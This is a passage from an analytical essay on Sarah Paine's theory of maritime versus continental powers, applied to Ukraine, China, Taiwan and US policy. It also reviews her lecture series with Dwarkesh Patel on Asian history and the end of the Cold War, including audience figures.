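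She told Smith, in Noahpinion, that a further reason for the war is that a successful democracy in Ukraine would threaten Putin personally, because Russians would ask why they cannot live the same way. This argument is persuasive, but it is about dictatorship rather than geography, since a democratic Russia would have the same plains and neighbours.

Her policy follows the British pattern. She thinks the West should arm Ukraine, refuse to recognise Russia's conquests and keep sanctions in place until Russia changes course, then let it back in. She distinguishes this from Iraq and Afghanistan because the Ukrainians are doing the fighting themselves. Patel suggested that the idea of death ground was also a reason for a ceasefire that let Putin save face, but Paine answered that Putin "will be back for more". She offers a way out to Russia instead, probably under another government and after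 an argument about reparations.

In the 2025 essay Paine adds that the longer the war lasts, the weaker Moscow will become. That may be true, but Ukraine suffers most of the harm. By her own account of negative-sum war, each further year of fighting destroys more of the country that Western aid is meant to save. Her best answer is that Ukrainians have chosen to fight, which holds for as long as they continue to make that choice.

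### China and Taiwan

China is the harder case, because it has a long coast and became rich through seaborne trade. Paine told Patel that a continental location "is not a choice". China's dangers historically came over land from the north and northwest, so its rulers needed a large standing army. China built Zheng He's great fleets in the fifteenth century, when it had money to spare. The American Interest's *China Sets Sail* (2010) similarly explains China's continental outlook, and notes that before 1840 China faced virtually no sustained threat from the ocean.

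She judges China's navy by six conditions for maritime power from Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American naval theorist of the late nineteenth century. A country needs an ocean moat, good internal transport, reliable access to the open sea, a dense coastal population, a people engaged in commerce and a stable government that promotes trade. China meets some of these, but it has 13 neighbours on land and seven by sea, and its ships have to leave through shallow waters full of islands. Paine argues that in a war its neighbours could close those waters with submarines, drones, aircraft and shore artillery. Germany had the same problem in both world wars, when its large fleets could not reliably get past the British. China depends even more on imports than Germany did, especially for food and energy.

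This is a good argument about what China could do in a war, but a weaker one about what China wants, since a country so dependent on shipping has ordinary commercial reasons to build a navy. Harmon, who is not writing about Paine, describes China in *Innovation and Historical Continuity in Great Power Competition* as moving towards seeing itself as a "mixed power" with large maritime interests. Foreign Affairs, introducing its podcast interview with Paine, similarly called China continental "in most but not all ways". When a listener at Hudson asked whether China was converting itself into a maritime power, Paine said it had benefited hugely from the maritime order, but that bitterness over past humiliations by foreigners got in the way. She doubted it could complete the change, partly because it had so few friends.

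Her strongest evidence that China has a continental outlook is the territory it claims, which includes land held by India, Bhutan and Nepal as well as Taiwan and much of the South China Sea. She is less persuasive when she describes Belt and Road loans as financial war and limits on rare-earth exports as resource warfare, because economic pressure is also the main weapon she recommends to the maritime powers. The two sides may have different purposes, if one uses it to enforce common rules and the other to escape them, but using economic pressure does not by itself show that a country is a continental power.

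She thinks China would gain most by letting Taiwan govern itself and trading with it, because an invasion would devastate the island and ruin China's own commerce. She nevertheless takes Xi Jinping's statements seriously because of the Communist Party's position at home. She told Patel that the party has lost its moral authority through corruption and that growth is slowing, which leaves nationalism as its only remaining appeal. Here too the motive comes from the regime, and geography mostly determines how much China would lose by trying to take the island.

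She declined to estimate the odds of an invasion. She supports preparing for one while keeping the American commitment ambiguous, because a firm promise might encourage Taiwan to take risks. Patel asked whether an island of some twenty million people was worth risking nuclear war. Paine said that the whole order depends on the rule that large countries may not destroy small ones, but that the United States could uphold the rule without sending forces, by refusing to recognise the conquest and sanctioning China indefinitely. Such sanctions would require many countries that trade heavily with China to cooperate for far longer than a war might last.

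### Maritime conquerors and continental democracies

The obvious historical objection is that maritime powers took a great deal of territory. In *Historian talks about how Trump is forging a new world order*, Inskeep (2026) interviewed Daniel Immerwahr, whose book *How to Hide an Empire* is a history of how the United States has run or influenced large parts of the world. Immerwahr does not discuss Paine in the interview, but this history is hard to reconcile with any account of America as uninterested in land.

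Paine has a partial answer. In the Hudson lecture she said that the United States began as a continental empire. It fought Mexico and the Native Americans, bought land from France and Russia, warned other powers to stay out of the hemisphere and was proud of all this. Mahan then persuaded Americans that wealth came from trade. Paine told Smith that maritime empires took territory mainly for its products or as bases along trade routes, and eventually learned that they profited more from common rules.

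This is a reasonable account of how policy changed, but conquest continued overseas. The United States annexed Hawaii and took the Philippines and Puerto Rico in 1898, after Mahan had published his case for sea power. British India was far more than a trading post. A listener at Hudson suggested that Britain's empire outlasted Portugal's because it combined land and sea power. America is also safe partly because its earlier conquests left it with oceans on two sides and no strong neighbour on land.

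Smith listed maritime states that had fallen under military or authoritarian rule, including Japan in the 1930s, England under Oliver Cromwell, Indonesia under Suharto and Athens in 411 BC. He asked Paine whether data showed that maritime powers were less prone to dictatorship. She said in Noahpinion that she had no such data, but guessed that the risk was highest where a large army was stationed in the capital and legal institutions were weak.

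That is a sensible guess, and it gives institutions at least as much weight as coastlines. Germany's history supports it, since the country has always had land neighbours but has behaved very differently under different governments. A proper test would sort countries by their exposure to invasion, then compare how often each group attacked its neighbours or lost its government to a coup. Without such a test, Paine's theory works better as an account of the pressures on a state than as a prediction of what it will do.

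### What navies cannot do

*The Limits of Sea Power* (Grygiel, 2021) doesn't address Paine, but it raises a military problem for the wider theory. People live on land, so a maritime power has to turn command of the sea into political results ashore. A blockade hurts only an enemy that depends on the sea, and even then it cannot push an army out of a province. Continental allies can do that, but they may make a separate peace, as Washington and London feared Stalin would during the Second World War. Grygiel concludes that sea powers usually end up managing their continental rivals instead of defeating them.

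Paine would accept most of Grygiel's argument. She says that Britain had to pay land powers for help because its navy could not defeat a continental enemy, and she treats patient containment as the goal. They differ more over land routes. Grygiel thinks railways and pipelines across Eurasia could weaken a maritime power's control, while Paine expects little from them because shipping is so much cheaper. A government preparing for a blockade might still pay more for land routes.

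The Iran war of 2026 exposed another limit. According to War on the Rocks' *What's Going On In Iran?*, the United States resumed its naval blockade of Iran in July, but diplomats were still trying to reopen the Strait of Hormuz in the autumn. Paul Viscovich argues in CIMSEC's *Iran War Series* that American forces could effectively stop Iranian attacks on the strait only by seizing and holding the coast from which Iran launches them. Talmadge and Karlin (2026), in *The end of the American way of war?*, add that the war undermined the assumption that American bases and surface ships near an enemy would be safe. Although none of them is responding to Paine, her argument about China's enclosed seas applies here in reverse. If cheap weapons on shore can close narrow waters, a continental state can use them against maritime powers too.

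### Her warning to the United States

In 2018 Paine was fairly relaxed about American policy. She told her audience at Hudson that the United States, which had left the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement, would join later. By 2025 she thought Washington was drifting towards a continental approach. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay she cites tariffs on trading partners, quarrels with Canada and Mexico, the paralysis of international institutions, and talk of absorbing Canada, seizing Greenland and retaking the Panama Canal. She objects to tariffs but not to sanctions, because tariffs tax trade with friends to protect domestic producers, while sanctions penalise particular conduct.

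In Paine's view, the oceans were only part of what made the United States safe, and she fears that its former partners will form alliances without it. The United States would then be alone in facing China, which has about four times its population and a much larger manufacturing base. In her worst case, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea would all treat an isolated United States as their main enemy.

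In *Anti-Trump Geopolitics from a Naval War College Professor*, Francis Sempa argues that the real purpose of Paine's essay is to use the respectability of geopolitics against Donald Trump's America First policy. Paine is openly hostile to Trump, and she had told Smith that the Republican Party was committing suicide. But she had set out the same theory in 2018, when she was far less worried about Washington, so she did not invent it for this purpose. Her prediction can also be checked whatever her politics. If she is right, allies that Washington threatens will gradually move their trade and defence arrangements elsewhere, and will be slow to come back under a friendlier president.

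## The lectures with Dwarkesh Patel and their audience

Paine explained maritime and continental powers to a podcast audience in 2023, two years before her essay in *Foreign Affairs*. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, studied computer science and started the show in college while deciding what to do with his life. He is best known for long interviews with people who build AI, including the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. His book *The Scaling Era* collects excerpts from these interviews. According to INBOUND's speaker biography, *Dwarkesh Patel*, *Time* put him on its 2024 list of the hundred most influential people in AI.

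Patel had been reading military history for months when he asked on Twitter whom he should interview about the Second World War. Tanner Greer, an essayist who writes about China and strategy, recommended Paine. Patel told this story in a 2024 progress update on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he also said that he chooses guests by asking whether he would learn a lot from spending two weeks preparing for them, and cares little how famous they are. Paine later reminded him that she had been "an unknown academic" when he cold-called her. She was unknown to the general public, but specialists had been reviewing her books since the 1990s.

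### From one interview to seven lectures

The first interview came out in October 2023 and runs nearly two and a half hours. Paine then offered to turn her material into lectures. *Sarah Paine & Dwarkesh Patel Lecture Series* (Patel, 2024) announced three live events in San Francisco, on Japan at war (23 October), Mao Zedong (28 October) and "The Intervening Powers" (1 November). Substack, the newsletter company, hosted them. Each was a one-hour lecture followed by ninety minutes of discussion with Patel.

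Patel released the recordings in a different order in January 2025, beginning with *The war for India (lecture & interview)* on the Dwarkesh Podcast. This is probably the lecture he had announced as "The Intervening Powers", since it covers Soviet, American and Chinese meddling in South Asia. *Why Japan lost WWII (lecture & interview)* and *How Mao conquered China (lecture & interview)* followed within two weeks.

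Patel still had questions, so he invited her back. The second series began in July 2025 with *How Imperial Japan defeated Tsarist Russia & Qing China* (2025), continued with *How Hitler almost starved Britain* (2025) and *How Russia sabotaged China's rise* (2025), and ended in December with a lecture on the end of the Cold War. The two series total seven lectures, although Patel thanked her for six at the end. She gave at least four of them to a live audience, including the three in 2024 and the last one, in which she speaks to people in the room. In January 2026 his channel posted short clips of her on the Soviet collapse, apparently cut from the December lecture.

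Paine opens the early lectures with a disclaimer that her views are not those of the government or the Naval War College, then tells the audience how she will organise the talk. She organises the India lecture around the analogy of a game. Some decisions set the playing field, alliances determine the teams, and she finishes with the "plays", or techniques, that a government can use.

The first decision she discusses is Mao's conquest of Tibet in 1950. China built roads across Tibet between 1950 and 1957, and India did not discover them until 1958. The roads let China send troops to places India could not reach. In 1962, while the Soviet Union was busy with the Cuban Missile Crisis, China seized the Aksai Chin plateau. China got the land it wanted, but India doubled its army within ten years and raised ten mountain divisions. Paine suspects that the world order would look very different if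 the two countries had worked together.

The second decision she discusses is Eisenhower's alliance with Pakistan, meant to help wall off the Soviet Union. India assumed that Pakistan would point its American weapons at India, and Eisenhower later admitted that the plan had been a terrible error. Paine advises finding out who regards whom as the main enemy before getting involved. Pakistan and China both saw India as a problem, and India and the Soviet Union both saw China as one. The United States wanted India and Pakistan to unite against communism, but each wanted American aid to use against the other.

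In her lecture on Russia and China, Paine returns to the subject of her doctoral thesis. She describes about ten occasions when, in her view, Moscow held China back. One was in 1945, when Soviet troops took Manchuria from Japan and carried off 83 per cent of the region's electrical power equipment and 86 per cent of its mining equipment. Paine connects these episodes with the rule that a continental empire should not allow a great power on its border.

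The examples show that Soviet policy repeatedly harmed China. They are less convincing as evidence that Moscow was always trying to weaken China, because Paine herself attributes other motives to Stalin, including his struggle with Trotsky and his fear of a two-front war. She also says that the Soviet Union gave the Communists stockpiled Japanese military equipment in Manchuria and trained them to use it. She calls this aid essential to their victory, which left Moscow with a united China as a neighbour. She replies that Stalin advised Mao to stop at the Yangtze, perhaps hoping to keep the country divided, and that Mao ignored him.

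### Who or what ended the Cold War

In *Why Russia Lost the Cold War*, Paine starts with an answer many Americans would give, that Ronald Reagan did it. Reagan expanded the armed forces, deployed missiles in Europe, funded anti-communist insurgents and tried to build a missile shield. The Soviet Union tried to keep up with countries whose combined economies were seven times the size of its own. The CIA thought Moscow might be spending up to 20 per cent of national output on defence. Paine says the true figure was at least 40 or 50 per cent, and that some people put it at 70. The United States spent less than 8 per cent.

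She then considers the roles of other Americans. Under Gerald Ford, the United States signed the Helsinki Accords, which the Soviet Union had wanted because they confirmed its postwar borders. The accords also contained human rights clauses that nobody expected Moscow to enforce. Dissidents began holding their governments to these clauses, and Jimmy Carter made human rights a theme of his foreign policy. Supporters of Richard Nixon can point to his opening to China. China and the Soviet Union had fought on their border in 1969, and Moscow now had to pay for nuclear-armed mechanised forces along a second enormous frontier.

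Another explanation is about submarines. Nuclear deterrence depends on being able to strike back after an attack. From Carter's presidency on, American submarines hunted Soviet ones in their home waters, and Moscow feared that it could lose this ability in a first strike. In 1987 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev complained to his American hosts that they knew where his submarines were, but he did not know where theirs were.

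Paine points out that the account so far is half-court tennis, because it covers only what the United States did. She then turns to the Soviet side, beginning with the empire in Eastern Europe. Poland's government ran out of money in 1988 and tried to raise food prices, which led to strikes. It let the Solidarity movement into political talks in return for calling off the strikes. In the elections that followed in 1989, Solidarity won all but one of the seats it was allowed to contest. That autumn, a reporter at a news conference asked an East German official, Günter Schabowski, when new travel rules would take effect. He didn't know, so he guessed "immediately". Crowds went to the Berlin Wall, and the guards at one crossing opened the gate.

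Another explanation is economic. Factory managers understated their stocks and exaggerated their needs to secure supplies, so planners worked from false figures. Between 20 and 40 per cent of crops rotted. Oil provided up to 55 per cent of the Soviet budget, and its price collapsed just as Moscow was supporting many poor allies in the Third World. By 1990 there were also about 76 ethnic rebellions in the Soviet Union.

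Many of Gorbachev's former colleagues blamed him. He expected Eastern Europeans to thank him for their freedom and keep some form of socialism, and he thought NATO would dissolve if the Warsaw Pact did. Others thought the army should have fired on the demonstrators, as China's did. Others blamed Boris Yeltsin, who dissolved the Soviet Union with the leaders of Ukraine and Belarus. Paine also credits Yeltsin with removing the Communist Party's guaranteed monopoly on power from the constitution, but the Soviet parliament did that in March 1990, under Gorbachev.

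Paine ends by drawing two opposite conclusions from the same evidence, either that a state with this many problems was bound to fail or that it took every one of them to end the Cold War on Western terms. Anatoly Kovalev, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, held the second view and thought that removing any one factor would have changed the outcome. Paine adds to this version Helmut Kohl and the elder George Bush, who hurried German unification through before Gorbachev could fall from power. West Germany paid Gorbachev as he made concessions, with five billion marks when he accepted unification and fifteen billion later. Some of the money built flats for returning Soviet soldiers, which Paine says was meant to have them buying furniture instead of planning a coup.

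She doesn't choose between the two conclusions, and asks only for an answer more complicated than "Ronnie did it". But her explanations answer different questions. Central planning and cheap oil help explain why the Soviet state was in trouble. The revolts and the army's restraint explain why its empire broke up when it did, and Kohl and Bush help explain why Germany ended up united and in NATO. So a serious Soviet crisis could have been very likely even though the peaceful settlement was not.

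Many of the former Soviet officials whom Paine quotes had taken part in the disaster they were explaining, and she sometimes draws conclusions that their testimony cannot support. Kovalev said that Moscow would not accept the break-up of Iraq during the Gulf War, and Paine takes this as the reason Bush stopped the ground war after 100 hours. Kovalev's statement is good evidence of what Moscow wanted, but not of why Bush stopped.

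She also says that careful treatment of Gorbachev gave Eastern Europe twenty years before Vladimir Putin began consolidating his power. Putin became president in 2000, about a decade after German unification.

### Patel's questions

Patel thought it more puzzling that the Soviet Union had lasted 74 years. Paine attributed its survival to coercion. She said a dictatorship can watch people through several intelligence services, control what they know and pay off an elite, and she pointed out that North Korea survives this way despite its famines.

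Patel then suggested that oil had kept the Soviet Union going. Its growth was already slowing when it found huge fields in Siberia in 1959, and by his figures oil brought in 80 per cent of its hard currency between 1973 and 1985. He asked whether the country would have collapsed thirty years earlier without those fields. "I don't know," Paine said, but it could not have afforded its programmes in Africa. She was right to stop there, because it is much harder to say what a Soviet government would have done without the oil money than to say what the money paid for.

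Patel also asked why the Red Army, which had crushed revolts in Hungary and Czechoslovakia, did not intervene in 1989. Paine attributed this to a change of generation. Gorbachev and others his age had been horrified as young communists by what happened in Czechoslovakia in 1968, and they could not bring themselves to do it again. Her explanation suggests that the outcome was not inevitable, since older leaders with the same bankrupt economy might have sent the tanks.

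Their sharpest disagreement was about whether American foreign policy had mattered much. Patel wondered if the contest for Third World countries was a sideshow, given that capitalism was more productive. Paine replied that liberal economies could prove themselves only in places that somebody had protected, such as Western Europe and Japan. This is convincing for those countries. But when Patel then asked about the dictators Washington had supported against communists, she did not answer him and instead talked about the generosity of the postwar generation and the success of the Marshall Plan.

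Paine's distrust of Soviet statistics is also a problem for her own lecture, because its claim that the arms race ruined the Soviet economy depends on estimates of defence spending that range from 40 to 70 per cent of output.

The closest she came to saying anything of substance about AI in this discussion was her warning that the technology businesses Patel covers depend on university research.

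### How many people watched

Patel was already calling Paine his most popular guest in 2024. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer episode for the launch of his book, he joked that by minutes watched he hosted a Sarah Paine podcast and occasionally talked about AI. He ranked David Reich, a geneticist who studies ancient DNA, second, followed by Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, with the heads of the AI laboratories further down.

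Publicly available numbers broadly support him. The table uses LunarCrush's *@dwarkeshpatel Dwarkesh Patel*, a social media tracking page, as it stood around mid-February 2026. LunarCrush counts "engagements", which are not necessarily views, but its count of 4.9 million for the India lecture is close to the 4.8 million YouTube views recorded for Patel's *The war for India (lecture & interview)* (2025). The July 2025 figure is an undated YouTube view count for Patel's *How Imperial Japan defeated Tsarist Russia & Qing China* (2025).

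| Released | Subject | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2023 | First interview | 4.6 million |
| 16 January 2025 | India and Pakistan | 4.9 million |
| 25 January 2025 | Japan's defeat in the Second World War | 1.7 million |
| 30 January 2025 | Mao | 2.2 million |
| 25 July 2025 | Japan's victories over China and Russia | 1.4 million (views) |
| 5 September 2025 | Britain against Hitler | 1.2 million |
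| 31 October 2025 | Russia and China | No figure |
| 19 December 2025 | The end of the Cold War | 1.2 million |

Her lead comes mostly from the first interview and the India lecture. Patel's November 2025 interview with the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever had reached 1.2 million views, level with her lectures on Britain and the Cold War. His interview with Nadella that month had about 312,000. Older episodes have had longer to gain views, so the falling numbers do not necessarily mean interest in her was fading. Some of her short clips did better than any full episode. One on the Soviet Union, from March 2024, had 9.1 million engagements.

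These numbers don't identify the viewers, but the podcast's usual subjects and advertisers point to a technology audience. Scale AI, for example, used the India episode to promote an AI model for military planners. But Paine's most popular episodes drew several times as many people as most of Patel's interviews with technology executives, so many of her viewers probably came for the history. Commenters on the 2023 interview, titled *WW2, Taiwan, Ukraine, & Maritime vs Continental Powers* on YouTube, included a Ukrainian and a Pole who thought she had described their region accurately, and a British viewer who was impressed that she could explain Britain's mistake in the First World War in two sentences.

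Historians have mostly directed their published criticism at her books, and the commenters were nearly all admirers. Several especially liked how readily she said "I don't know". They were harder on Patel, accusing him of working through a prepared list and asking too many what-if questions. In that interview he had kept asking when Hitler could have stopped and still kept an empire. Paine eventually told him that the question didn't fit Hitler, who had written down plans that included much more than uniting Germans.

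The complaint is a little unfair to Patel. Any claim that something caused an event implies that the event would have gone differently without it, and what-if questions are one way to test that. Paine herself used a what-if argument, Kovalev's about the Cold War, to support one of her two conclusions.
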